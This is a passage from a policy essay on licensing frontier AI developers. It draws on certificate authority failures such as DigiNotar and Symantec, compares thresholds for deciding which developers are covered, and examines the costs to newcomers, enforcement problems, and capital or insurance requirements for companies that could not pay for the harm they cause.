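The intruder instead came in over the network, breaking into public web servers that ran outdated software on June 17, 2011, then moving into the office network and reaching the certificate servers by July 1. Hoogstraaten and colleagues, investigators at the Dutch security company Fox-IT, found that the intruder had compromised all eight certificate servers. According to Fox-IT's interim report, *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach* (Prins, 2011), the servers all belonged to one Windows domain, so a single username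 and a weak password opened every one of them. None of the servers Fox-IT examined had antivirus software.

The smartcards didn't help much either. Log entries suggest that staff had left some private keys active, which would have let the intruder use them without entering the room. The first false certificate dates from July 10, and the investigators eventually identified 531.

DigiNotar had an automated test that compared issued certificates with its office records, but the test had stopped working. When staff restored it on July 19, it revealed the intrusion. They revoked the false certificates they found, hired a security firm and believed by the end of July that they had contained the problem. They missed a certificate for Google's websites because the system had no record of it.

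Starting on August 4, someone used that certificate to intercept traffic to Google from 298,140 internet addresses, 95% of them in Iran. The number of people affected is uncertain because several can share an address. On August 28 an Iranian user posted on a Google forum that his Chrome browser had rejected the certificate, which DigiNotar, its auditor and the regulator had all missed. Chrome detected it because the browser applied extra checks to certificates for Google's own sites.

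The Dutch government withdrew its trust in DigiNotar on September 3, and most browser makers that hadn't already done so followed. The regulator ended the company's registration on September 14, and a court declared it bankrupt on September 20. According to the SANS Internet Storm Center, the regulator concluded from Fox-IT's findings that DigiNotar had violated ETSI TS 101 456 on quite a few points. That was one of the standards in the auditor's certificate. Either security had deteriorated since the audit or the auditor had missed the problems, and a regulator who relied on the certificate would have been misled either way.

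DigiNotar's victims were not protected by the wealth of its parent, VASCO, a listed American security company that had owned it since January 2011 and survived its bankruptcy. India lets companies count a parent's wealth toward the required minimum, but such a rule would not have given the victims a claim on VASCO's money. The amounts in present laws are also very small for a failure of this size. Spain's €1.5 million would come to about €5 for each affected address, and India's guarantee to about 17 rupees, which was then less than 40 American cents.

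The license also covered the wrong product. Dutch law required the regulator to supervise qualified certificates, as van Eijk explains in *The DigiNotar Case*, but the false Google certificate was an ordinary website certificate. Companies issuing those had only to meet the browser makers' conditions, and the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom complained in *DigiNotar breach leads to grave security concerns* (2011) that supervision was limited. Yet DigiNotar used the same network for both products. A license for frontier AI would have the same gap if it covered the cluster where a developer trains its largest model but not the office computers that staff can use to reach it.

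In March 2011, before the DigiNotar attack, an intruder who left the same signature obtained nine false certificates through a reseller for Comodo, a larger authority. Comodo noticed within hours, revoked all nine and told the browser makers, who continued to trust it. DigiNotar kept its breach quiet for more than five weeks. It also stored its logs on the servers that the intruder controlled, so it could never establish how many false certificates existed. van der Meulen (2013), in *DigiNotar*, blames weak oversight, too little attention to security and the lack of an effective plan for limiting the damage. A rule requiring logs to be kept on separate servers would have done more to limit the damage than extra physical security.

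### Licensed authorities in India, Europe and Taiwan

The National Informatics Centre (NIC), the Indian government's information technology agency, held a license from the Controller of Certifying Authorities, the official who administers the 2000 Rules. On July 2, 2014, Google learned that NIC had issued false certificates for several of its websites. The Controller revoked NIC's authority to issue certificates the next day and reported that an intruder had compromised its issuing process. He counted four false certificates, three for Google's sites and one for Yahoo's. Google knew of others and concluded that the extent of the breach was unknown.

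Because NIC was a government body, its case is not a test of India's minimum capital or guarantee requirements, but it is evidence against the security and audit rules, which did apply to NIC. Windows users were exposed because Microsoft trusted certificates approved by the Controller. Mozilla had never added the Controller to its trusted list, so Firefox users were not exposed. Google then limited Chrome to accepting the Controller's certificates only for seven Indian domains, which in effect penalized the licensing authority for its license holder's failure.

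More recent removals resulted from poor compliance rather than known attacks. In March 2024 Entrust, a large American company, learned that more than 26,000 of its certificates lacked a required link. Industry rules gave it five days to revoke them. Instead it kept issuing more for a time and resisted revoking the existing ones, to spare customers disruption. In June Google announced that Chrome would stop trusting new Entrust certificates later that year, citing a pattern of failures and broken promises over several years. Mozilla and Apple followed. The United States doesn't license issuers of ordinary website certificates, but Entrust also had a Spanish subsidiary with qualified status under eIDAS.

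In May 2025 Google gave similar reasons for removing NetLock, a Hungarian company, and Chunghwa Telecom, Taiwan's largest telephone company. Chrome would reject certificates they issued after July 31. NetLock was a qualified provider under eIDAS. Taiwan had no license with a capital minimum, but its electronic signature law required certificate authorities to get official approval for their written practices, and Chunghwa also ran certificate services for the government. Entrust and Chunghwa would have passed almost any plausible financial requirement. Google objected to how they handled known mistakes, and an assessor could learn little about that from a balance sheet or a staff list.

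### What the incident records can and can't tell

These cases show that licensed authorities can fail badly, but not that they fail as often as unlicensed ones. The cases leave out authorities that did not fail, many of which were also licensed.

In a much broader study, Serrano and colleagues examined more than 1,300 reports, mostly from Mozilla's public issue tracker, and confirmed 379 incidents. All but one dated from between 2008 and February 2019. Callan and Soroko (2019) report in *Root Causes 52* that the most common type, at 38.5%, was a certificate with fields that broke the industry's rules. Another 10.3% involved faulty services for checking whether a certificate had been revoked. Most incidents were therefore far less serious than DigiNotar's.

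The leading causes of mis-issued certificates were software bugs and failures to follow industry or browser rules, according to Help Net Security's *Analysis reveals the most common causes behind mis-issued SSL/TLS certificates*. Some authorities misunderstood a rule or didn't know about it. Others made a business decision to break one, for example by backdating certificates to evade a ban on an obsolete signing method. Better engineers might have prevented some of the bugs and misunderstandings, but capital and secure premises would have prevented very few. It's also hard to see how either capital or premises would stop a company from breaking the rules on purpose.

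The ten authorities with the most incidents had almost as many as the other 67 combined. DigiCert had the most, but it was also one of the largest issuers, with 12.6 million unexpired certificates in the logs in March 2019, and it had bought the business of Symantec, which had the third most. Raw counts are therefore weak evidence of how careful an authority is. *PKI Incident Reporting Trends*, a 2025 conference paper, extends the record to December 2021 and draws on the authorities' own descriptions of what went wrong.

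Serrano and colleagues sorted incidents by authority, country, year, type and cause, but not by whether a government had licensed the authority. The evidence on licensing is mostly individual cases, with no controlled comparison. This is one of the few industries where a researcher could attempt such a comparison, because browsers apply similar rules to licensed and unlicensed authorities and the logs contain certificates from both. It would have to account for each authority's size and country, and for companies choosing whether to seek qualified status.

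High financial minimums could exclude organizations that would go on to become major providers. India's net worth requirement would probably have kept out Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit that gives certificates away, when it opened in 2015. Its budget for 2019 was under $4 million, yet in March of that year it had issued about two-thirds of the unexpired certificates in the logs that Serrano and colleagues consulted. Grindal (2024) credits it with the majority of certificates for which the authority checks only that the applicant controls the web address.

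In February 2020 Let's Encrypt discovered that a software bug had affected about 3 million certificates. It disclosed the bug the same day and revoked more than half of them within a week, but left over a million in place to avoid breaking the websites that used them. Browser makers had criticized other authorities for similar delays in revoking certificates, though Let's Encrypt was much more open about what it was doing.

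### How public logs caught what audits missed

Engineers at Google designed Certificate Transparency, the system of public logs, after the DigiNotar breach. Before issuing a certificate, an authority sends a draft to at least two logs, usually run by different companies. Each log's operator returns a signed timestamp, which commits the operator to publishing the entry, normally within 24 hours. The authority includes the timestamps in the finished certificate, and Chrome has refused new certificates without them since 2018. Website owners and researchers can search the logs for certificates that nobody ordered.

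The design makes it hard for an operator to remove an entry unnoticed. Software calculates a short fingerprint of each certificate, then keeps combining the fingerprints in pairs until one is left. That last fingerprint depends on every entry, so changing any certificate changes it. Anyone can use about 30 intermediate fingerprints to confirm that a certificate is in a log of a billion entries, because 2^30 is slightly more than a billion.

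Symantec, a multibillion-dollar security company and one of the largest certificate authorities, provided the best example. In September 2015 Google searched the logs and found a certificate for its own website that it had never requested. Symantec said that employees had created it during testing. It fired them and reported 23 such test certificates. Google found more within minutes by searching the logs. Symantec looked again and reported another 164 certificates for other organizations' sites and 2,458 for unregistered web addresses.

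In January 2017 an independent researcher, Andrew Ayer, found further suspicious certificates in the logs. The investigation grew to cover about 30,000 certificates that Symantec's partners had issued without proper oversight. Outside auditors had regularly examined Symantec and some of these partners. Google decided to phase out trust in Symantec's certificates, and Symantec sold its certificate business to DigiCert that year.

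Auditors have failed partly because they check only a sample of certificates. Suppose an authority issues a million certificates in a year and 164 of them are false. An auditor who checks 1,000 at random has only about a 15% chance of seeing a false one. A log lets each website's owner check every certificate issued in the site's name. An auditor was also the main offender in seven of the 379 incidents that Serrano and colleagues studied, and browser makers have refused to accept some auditors' work.

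AI developers have nothing quite like this. Website owners can recognize a false certificate immediately because they know which ones they ordered. Nobody outside an AI developer can recognize a dangerous model or a poorly guarded copy of its weights as easily. A public log of training runs or incidents could still expose broken promises, but outsiders would need more information to interpret it.

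### Why browser makers could punish

Finding a false certificate mattered more because browser makers could act against the authority that issued it. An authority that loses a major browser has almost nothing to sell, and Chrome alone had about 68% of desktop browsing in January 2019. Serrano and colleagues found that the main browser programs all reserve the right to remove an authority at their own discretion, so a browser maker doesn't have to prove its case in court first.

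Browser makers have also learned to stop trusting a certificate provider without breaking much of the web. In 2011 the Dutch government had to replace certificates in a hurry, and Microsoft delayed its update in the Netherlands to give it time. When Chrome stopped trusting new certificates from Entrust, it continued to accept those issued before the cutoff, so existing websites kept working and their owners had until their certificates expired to switch to a competitor. A regulator that suspended a major AI developer's license would find it harder to protect customers, who may have built products around one company's model.

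Serrano and colleagues identified cases in which the concentration of power in browser makers arguably contributed to an incident, and they warned of conflicts of interest. Google, for example, makes Chrome and is also a certificate authority. The nearest equivalents to browser makers in AI are the cloud companies that rent computing power to developers, and several of the largest own stakes in the developers they would have to cut off.

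The EU's 2024 amendments will limit browser makers' discretion by requiring browsers to recognize the website certificates of qualified European providers. Browser makers may take precautions when they have well-founded concerns about a security breach, but they must notify the authorities, and the supervisor can require them to restore recognition. More than 500 researchers and security experts signed an open letter against the plan in 2023, partly because it would make it harder for browsers to override a government's approval. DigiNotar kept its government approval for two weeks after browsers began to reject its certificates.

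## Deciding which developers need a license, and who is shut out

Frontier AI development has no clear boundary, whereas a certificate authority is easy to identify because its business is signing certificates. A license that covers too few developers will miss a dangerous one, but covering too many may mean that a start-up or university needs a compliance department it can't afford. Similarly, India's net worth rule for certificate authorities would probably have kept out Let's Encrypt.

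Congress has moved closer to licensing since the summer. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). None of the three main frontier bills now in Congress, including a revised FRONTIER Act, would override stronger state laws, so a state could still try to license developers. MONITOR would license models rather than developers, which leaves open which companies should have to prove their capacity.

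### The case for regulating companies

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that frontier AI law should mainly cover large developers instead of particular models or uses. Rules on uses often burden people who can't fix the problem. For example, a bank that buys an AI system is unlikely to detect a tendency to deceive that arose in training. Such rules can also apply very broadly. Under a 2025 Texas bill, an employer who advertised a job on social media might have had to write an impact assessment because the site's algorithm decides who sees the advertisement.

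Rules on models are hard to apply because developers constantly modify and combine models, which makes it unclear when one is new. Some dangers also don't come from any one model. A thief might steal an unpublished training method, or an employee might sabotage the company's safety systems. Two models could also be dangerous together if one is a skilled agent that knows nothing about biological weapons and the other is weaker but has that knowledge. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI companies to banks, whose products can become risky overnight if the company's procedures fail, whereas a pill that has left the factory doesn't change when its manufacturer gets careless.

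This reasoning suits capacity requirements, since companies, not models, have money, staff and buildings. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a range of possible duties, from disclosure to nuclear-style site licenses, but don't choose among them.

The sample law would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. A licensing law needs to include plans because developers must get the license before they start the activity. The July text of the FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, defines a large developer based only on the previous 36 months, so a newly funded company could finish training its first large model before it met the definition.

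*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) warns that company-level thresholds may catch huge firms in other industries that are only exploring AI. Counting only AI spending mostly solves this, though someone then has to decide which engineers and chips to include. The more serious objection, which Ball and Ramakrishnan raise themselves, is that models well behind the frontier might one day help many people build biological weapons. They think the largest developers would still need special rules if that happened, but admit they have no very good answer for other developers.

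### Choosing a trigger

Training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model, is the most common trigger. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites the European Union's threshold of 10^25 operations and a former American executive order's threshold of 10^26. California, New York and the FRONTIER Act also use 10^26. An H100, an AI chip introduced in 2022, performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second in training. At that rate, 10^26 operations would take about 69 million chip-hours and cost roughly $140 million at $2 an hour.

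Compute suits licensing well because a developer can estimate it before training starts. The California report adds that data center operators may be able to verify it. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that the EU, the United States and Britain have all relied on developers' own figures. Those figures depend on what the developer counts. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) argues that companies could hide much of their work by leaving out discarded branches of development.

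Compute is also becoming a worse guide to capability. Caputo (2025) thinks it worked well while companies improved models mainly through pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, because regulators could roughly predict what a bigger run would produce. Developers have since found large gains in later training and in running models for longer before they answer. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite OpenAI's o3-mini, which matched the full-size o1 in mathematics and coding within months, though its training probably used well under 10^26 operations.

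A fixed compute threshold also covers more companies every year as computing gets cheaper. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) suggests a moving threshold, such as a tenth of the compute used for the largest model at the time. If frontier training compute doubles every six months, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* estimates, a model that was once the largest would fall below that threshold after about 20 months, though it would be no less dangerous. Toner and Fist, who summarized a series of expert workshops in 2023, distinguish models that push into the unknown from models above some level of risk. A moving threshold keeps covering the first group but gradually stops covering older models in the second.

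Measured capability is closer than compute to what regulators care about, and the Center for Data Innovation prefers it to fixed compute thresholds. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines frontier AI as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of tests. But a regulator can't test a model before it exists, and a developer could avoid the license by not testing for dangerous capabilities. A regulator could get around the first problem by using the company's last model to decide whether it needs a license for the next.

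Revenue is easy to check but is a poor measure of danger. A company counts as a large developer under the FRONTIER Act only if it has both $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over three years. Safe Superintelligence, founded in 2024, had raised about $3 billion by the following spring without releasing a product. It could have spent all of that on training without becoming a large developer. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes another federal draft that applies the $50 million test even to its basic category of frontier developer, so such a company would fall outside that category too.

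| Trigger | Thresholds in laws and proposals | Who could slip through | Who might be caught needlessly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 10^25 operations (EU); 10^26 (California, New York, FRONTIER Act) | Makers of small or efficient models | Makers of ordinary models, once computing is cheap |
| AI spending | $1 billion a year (Ball and Ramakrishnan); $1 billion over three years (FRONTIER Act) | Companies that copy the frontier cheaply | Large firms with many harmless AI projects |
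| Revenue | $500 million a year (California); $50 million over three years (FRONTIER Act) | Developers with investors but no products | Established firms in other industries |
| Capability | Within a year of the best (*Frontier AI Auditing*) | Developers that conceal or avoid test results | Makers of capable models that are hard to misuse |

A law can join these triggers with "and" or with "or". The FRONTIER Act uses "and", which spares small companies but also exempts any developer that misses even one trigger. For a license, "or" seems better. A company would have to apply if it planned a training run above the compute threshold, planned to spend more than the spending threshold, or had recently built a model near the frontier. Some harmless companies would then have to apply for exemptions. Toner and Fist discuss this approach of covering many companies at first and letting them show that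 they should be exempt.

The thresholds will also need to change. LawAI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* explains that Congress can write a threshold into statute, making it harder to challenge in court, and let an agency refine it. The FRONTIER Act would tell the Commerce Department to review its thresholds every two years, but would only allow it to raise them. If dangerous capabilities become cheaper to develop, the Department may need to lower the thresholds.

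### How DeepSeek stayed below the lines

DeepSeek is the best-documented case of a capable developer below a compute threshold. The Chinese company released its V3 model in December 2024 and R1, which it built on V3, in January 2025. R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on mathematics and coding.

DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, or pieces of text, and the model uses 37 billion of its parameters to process each token. A standard estimate of training computation multiplies those two numbers together and then by six, which gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. That is about a third of the EU's threshold and a thirtieth of California's. The later training for R1 added comparatively little.

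DeepSeek estimated that training V3 cost about $5.6 million, assuming it rented chips at $2 an hour each. California's vetoed 2024 bill, SB 1047, covered new models that cost more than $100 million to train, so V3 would have fallen below its threshold. But the $5.6 million excluded earlier experiments, salaries and the purchase of chips. Outside analysts estimated that the company had invested far more in hardware, possibly over $1 billion. A threshold based on a company's total spending might therefore have covered DeepSeek even though one based on a single training run would not.

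This gap will probably recur. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language models halved about every eight months. At that rate, performance that takes 10^26 operations today would take 10^25 in a little over two years.

### Groups, renters and other hard cases

A developer could split its spending among several companies so that none reaches the threshold. Courts and regulators already have ways to treat related companies as one, including the common control tests in banking law, and Ball and Ramakrishnan think evasion would be obvious in such a small industry. The FRONTIER Act adds affiliates' revenue and spending together, but its July text defines an affiliate as a company that controls or is controlled by another "through an intermediary". Read literally, this leaves out a parent that owns its subsidiary directly.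 A court might well ignore the gap, but drafters should close it by writing "directly or indirectly".

A company that trains models on rented computers should count as a developer if it decides what to train. The FRONTIER Act counts amounts "paid or incurred", which might not include free computing from a cloud company that has invested in the developer. A spending rule should count free computing at its market price. Regulators could also ask cloud companies to identify large customers. The former executive order set reporting duties for clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations a second. A cluster at that limit could perform 10^26 operations in about a month at 40% efficiency. Toner and Fist warn that customers may divide their work to stay below such a limit, as people split bank transactions to avoid the $10,000 reporting threshold.

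Developers that publish their model weights need a license before release more than anyone, because suspending it afterward wouldn't recall the copies. They may also have little revenue. Licensing rules could also cover people who download and adapt these models. The FRONTIER Act counts the original training along with later modifications, so a university that made a minor change to a very large open model could arguably become a frontier developer. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines treat someone who modifies a model as its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original compute. This threshold is a sensible way to protect academic work. It is also safer than exempting universities outright, since a company could then avoid the license by moving a training run to a university partner.

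A license requirement is harder to enforce against foreign developers, but many of them want American customers. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, proposes a national registry of advanced models and penalties for businesses that buy services from unregistered ones. Businesses could also check that a developer has a license, much as employers already check that new hires may legally work, and customers would then do much of the enforcement. These checks would work less well for open weights that a business downloads and runs privately.

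### What a fixed requirement costs a newcomer

Suppose the license requires sixty qualified staff at $500,000 each, secure premises at $15 million, and audits and lawyers at $5 million. Every developer would then pay $50 million a year, whatever its size. The table compares this with a requirement that each developer spend 2% of its AI budget on the same things.

| Yearly AI budget | $50 million as a share of budget | Cost of a 2% requirement |
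|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | 0.25% | $400 million |
| $3.3 billion | 1.5% | $67 million |
| $333 million | 15% | $6.7 million |
| $40 million | 125% | $0.8 million |

The two middle rows are the yearly averages of the FRONTIER Act's thresholds for very large and large developers. The smallest company would fall below a spending trigger, but a capability trigger could still cover it, and a fixed requirement would then close it down. Every company could afford the 2% rule, but the smallest company's $0.8 million wouldn't pay for two of the sixty staff. A small company needs about as many people as a large one to guard a valuable model around the clock.

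A delay in licensing can cost a developer more than compliance. A developer spending $333 million a year would spend about $167 million during a six-month review if it kept its staff and chips. An established competitor could keep selling its existing models while it waited.

### Entry rules in other industries

The best-known international study of bank regulation, a comparison of 107 countries published by James Barth, Gerard Caprio and Ross Levine in 2004, gives reason for caution. Countries that restricted the entry of foreign banks tended to have more fragile banking systems. Stricter capital rules had no robust link to stability once other regulations were taken into account. Rules that forced banks to disclose accurate information and helped investors monitor them had a better record. Barth, Caprio and Levine called their results tentative, and a comparison between countries can't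 show that entry limits caused the fragility, because governments that shut out competitors may also supervise banks badly.

In a related study, Asli Demirgüç-Kunt, Luc Laeven and Levine examined more than 1,400 banks in 72 countries. They found a wider gap between lending and deposit rates where regulators were stricter about letting new banks enter, which suggests that customers paid for the lack of competition. The effect disappeared when they accounted for how well property rights were protected, so general differences in government may explain much of it.

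Outside banking, Simeon Djankov and colleagues studied the procedures for starting an ordinary business in 85 countries. Countries that required more procedures had more corruption and larger unofficial economies, but not better products. Morris Kleiner and Robert Kudrle found that stricter state licensing of American dentists raised prices but did not improve the dental health of Air Force recruits.

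Licensing rules can also get too much blame when few new firms enter a market. The number of new American banks collapsed after 2008, and many bankers blamed regulation. Robert Adams and Jacob Gramlich estimated that the weak economy and low interest rates alone would have caused at least 75% of the decline.

None of these studies measured rare catastrophes, so they can't rule out that an AI license would prevent one. But they do make it reasonable to expect that licensing would raise prices and reduce the number of newcomers, and to ask for evidence that it would improve safety.

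### Can a government enforce a license?

Kapoor and Narayanan made the leading case against licensing in 2023, in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*. They argued that malicious developers would ignore the requirement. Governments could watch data centers for large training runs, but falling costs would force them to watch ever smaller ones. Training an image classifier to a given standard became 44 times cheaper between 2012 and 2019. At that rate, a $1 billion model would cost $100 million after about four years. They concluded that, unless every capable developer complied voluntarily, governments would need extraordinary powers to enforce licensing, and that it would gain them a few years at most.

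They also feared that licensing would leave a handful of companies in control. If thousands of applications relied on one model, a flaw in it would affect them all. The model's owner would have great influence over what people could say to chatbots and what they heard back. Licensed companies could also dismiss their critics as amateurs and shape the rules to suit themselves.

The best reply on enforcement is that a capacity license is meant for companies with offices, investors and customers, and doesn't have to stop outlaws. Such companies could cause a disaster through carelessness, but they have too much to lose by operating illegally. According to *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024), a regulator acting as a gatekeeper must be able to identify the firms and observe what they develop, which may be easier in an industry with few firms. Frontier AI has few firms and they are easy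 to identify. Observing their work is harder, but a license could require access. The government could also make the newest chips available only to developers that accept oversight, as *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests.

Kapoor and Narayanan are probably right that any given capability will eventually spread beyond the license holders. A delay of a few years could still help, because each new generation of models is least understood when it first appears and defenders could use the time to prepare. Theft of the weights or open publication could greatly shorten that delay.

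Their warning about concentration is harder to answer. Ball and Ramakrishnan count only five to ten American firms at the frontier, so a license might exclude few existing competitors, but it could exclude new ones. Anthropic raised $124 million in its first funding round in 2021, and a high capital minimum would have excluded it at that stage.

A regulator that borrows its experts from the leading companies could plausibly be captured by them. North Carolina let practicing dentists run its dental licensing board, and the board sent at least 47 letters ordering non-dentists to stop selling cheap teeth whitening. In 2015 the Supreme Court held that the board wasn't immune from antitrust law. An AI regulator should keep employees of an applicant's competitors off its licensing panels and publish its reasons for refusing an applicant.

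### Ways to let newcomers in

The July FRONTIER Act would use tiers to reserve the heaviest duties for the largest companies, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office. Every frontier developer would publish reports on its models and report serious incidents. Large developers would also need a safety framework, an annual audit and registration. Very large ones, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would need an independent verifier as well. Rep. Obernolte's office says the sponsors wanted to spare start-ups.

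Tiers reduce protection somewhat, since a small developer with a dangerous model faces only light duties. They also give companies a reason to stop just short of the next tier. The July bill would give a developer as little as 90 days after reaching the large tier to publish its framework and hire an auditor. That may be enough time to prepare documents, but not to recruit sixty specialists or build a secure data center, so a capacity license should require companies to apply as they approach the threshold.

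A provisional license lets a newcomer start under tight limits while it builds capacity. Britain lets some new banks operate for up to a year while they finish hiring and raising capital, usually with total deposits of no more than £50,000. Australia introduced a two-year restricted license in 2018. Two of the banks that used it, Xinja and Volt, later gained full licenses but gave up banking in 2020 and 2022, returning their customers' deposits. After Xinja's exit, the regulator decided that new banks must launch both a deposit product and an income-earning product before getting a full license.

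The deposit cap works because it limits how much customers can lose. For an AI developer, the equivalent might be a ceiling on training compute and a ban on releasing models or weights. This is a weaker guarantee, because an efficient developer could build a model with dangerous capabilities under the ceiling. The regulator would need to test the models of provisionally licensed developers and be willing to end a license on schedule, even if the developer had nearly run out of money.

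Newcomers could also share what they can't afford alone. Several small developers might rent space in one approved data center and pay for a common security team. In the $50 million example, ten companies sharing the $15 million cost of premises would pay $1.5 million each, though each would still need its own people to judge its own models. But one break-in could expose all ten companies' weights. A newcomer might also depend on a cloud company that owned part of its largest rival, so the rules would need to require the host to serve all license holders on equal terms.

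Finally, the regulator could make the requirements depend on risk. A developer that trained a modest model and kept it offline might need five security staff, while one that gave a powerful model access to the internet might need fifty. This would waste less money than a flat minimum and exclude fewer newcomers. But an official would have to judge each model's risk before setting the requirements, and one reason for regulating capacity was to avoid depending on that judgment.

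## Setting a financial requirement

Once a law specifies which developers need a license, someone has to decide how much money each must have. The right amount depends on what the money is for. Guarding a bankrupt developer's models might cost $100 million, while the worst accidents would cost more than any company owns.

### Why a rich developer can be judgment-proof

Suppose a developer has $50 billion and could cause an accident that would cost $200 billion. The chance of the accident is 1% a year, and a precaution costing $600 million a year would cut it to 0.5%. The precaution would reduce society's expected loss from $2 billion a year to $1 billion, so it is worth its cost.

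For the developer it's a bad deal, because the developer can't lose more than its $50 billion. Its own expected loss would fall from $500 million a year to $250 million. It would be spending $600 million to save $250 million, so it declines. Dividing the cost of the precaution by the reduction in risk gives the stake at which it would accept:

$600 million / 0.005 = $120 billion

The same sum works for other precautions that would halve the risk.

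| Yearly cost of the precaution | Stake at which the developer would accept | Worthwhile for society? |
|---|---|---|
| $200 million | $40 billion | Yes |
| $600 million | $120 billion | Yes |
| $900 million | $180 billion | Yes |
| $1.1 billion | $220 billion | No |

With $50 billion at stake, the developer takes only the cheapest precaution. It would take more precautions if it had more to lose, so a financial requirement can help even if it falls well short of the worst possible harm. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gave an early formal account of how parties that can't pay for the harm they cause tend to take too little care and to take up some activities that aren't worth the risk.

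A developer can lack a financial incentive to take precautions that make an accident smaller instead of rarer. If a faster shutdown system cut the damage to $100 billion, society would gain $1 billion a year, but the developer would lose its $50 billion either way. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* uses the example of an AI system that kills a million people to argue that a company has no financial reason to limit harm beyond the point where damages would bankrupt it. The article proposes punitive damages, which could work if courts imposed them after smaller accidents, while the company could still pay.

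All these figures assume that a court would make the developer pay. If a criminal misused the model, the chance of the developer having to pay might be only 50%. The precaution would then save even a developer with unlimited capital at most $500 million a year, less than it costs, so no capital requirement would make it worthwhile for the developer. Requiring insurance has the same problem. In the Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), commenters objected that insurance probably wouldn't make AI companies bear the costs they cause unless the companies were also liable for them.

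A drafter should therefore settle liability first. California's law won't settle it. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) notes that the law doesn't focus on liability for harm and limits financial penalties to $1 million. A model bill summarized in the Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) would make developers strictly liable for catastrophes that their models cause, such as 100 deaths or $1 billion in property damage, so victims wouldn't have to prove negligence or a defect. But the summary mentions no duty to hold capital or insurance, and without one, victims could win in court and still go unpaid.

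### How much developers have to lose

In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) doubts that the main problem with the largest developers is that they would be unable to pay damages they owe. He tested whether they could pay $20 billion, which he considers the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. In mid-2025 Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each had net assets in the hundreds of billions and could easily have paid. Many start-ups probably couldn't have. He wasn't sure about OpenAI and Anthropic, which might have raised the money from investors.

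Trout thinks that the race for market share and founders' overconfidence distort decisions more. He doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would act much differently if they had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash in case of an accident. That's only an intuition, but it is a serious objection to using capital as an incentive, because the arithmetic above depends on managers calmly weighing a 1% chance of ruin.

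His $20 billion is only a limit on insurance, though, and the harm could be greater. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) compares a possible AI catastrophe with Hurricane Katrina, which caused an estimated $125 billion in damage, and with the coronavirus pandemic, which cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, more than even Alphabet could pay.

Trout's figures for the start-ups are also out of date, as their valuations have since risen enormously. Investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion in February 2026. Owners with that much to lose have a reason to avoid disaster, but a company can't pay claims with its valuation. It would have to raise the money by selling new shares, after the accident that created the claims had also driven down the share price.

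In a bankruptcy, victims would have to compete with a developer's other creditors for whatever was left. In November 2025 Altman said that OpenAI had commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years, mostly for computing, when its annualized revenue was about $20 billion. OpenAI could probably renegotiate some of those commitments, but its suppliers would still have claims. Anthropic's filing for its share sale discloses promises to indemnify others without any cap, according to Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*. The company had also paid a $1.5 billion copyright settlement that its insurance didn't fully cover.

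### Minimum assets or compulsory insurance?

A law could require developers either to hold a minimum amount of assets or to buy liability insurance. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) compares the two in a model where each person decides whether to take up a risky activity and how much care to take.

In Shavell's model, people's assets are fixed, so a minimum asset rule doesn't make anyone more careful. It works only by excluding people who have too little to lose. The best minimum is always below the full harm, because someone who can pay for nearly all the harm behaves nearly as well as someone who can pay for all of it, and excluding that person would mostly prevent useful activity. Companies, unlike the people in the model, can raise money, which Shavell thinks justifies a higher minimum, but they can also move assets out of victims' reach.

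Making a developer raise money just so it has more to lose is expensive. The developer in the example would need another $70 billion. If each dollar held in safe assets costs it 6 cents a year in lost returns, the requirement costs $4.2 billion a year, seven times the cost of the precaution. The comparison is a little unfair, because the same capital would encourage other precautions too. But a regulator that already knows which precaution it wants should require it directly.

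Insurance can create the same incentive for less money if the insurer can see how careful the developer is. Suppose the developer buys $70 billion of cover at a fair price. The premium is $700 million a year without the precaution and $350 million with it. The precaution then saves the developer $350 million in premiums and $250 million on its own stake, a total of $600 million, which is just enough to pay for it.

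If the insurer can't observe care, the premium is $700 million whether or not the developer is careful. Insurance can then slightly weaken the incentive to be careful, because paying the premium leaves the developer with $49.3 billion to lose instead of $50 billion. Shavell gives an example in which this changes the decision. A precaution costing 2.49 cuts the chance of a harm of 100 from 15% to 10%. Someone with assets of 50 takes the precaution because it reduces their expected loss by 2.50. After paying a premium of about 3.66, the same person would reduce their expected loss by only about 2.32, so they don't take it.

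Insurance is therefore better than minimum assets when insurers can monitor care, and either may be better when they can't. Even without monitoring, companies that must insure pay something for the risk they create, which discourages activities that aren't worth the risk. Kim and Koh's *Minimum Asset and Liability Insurance Requirements on Judgment-Proof Individuals* reworked the model for precautions that limit the size of an accident and found that banning judgment-proof parties altogether could be best. Applied literally to frontier AI, that finding could mean banning every developer.

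### Would insurers make developers safer?

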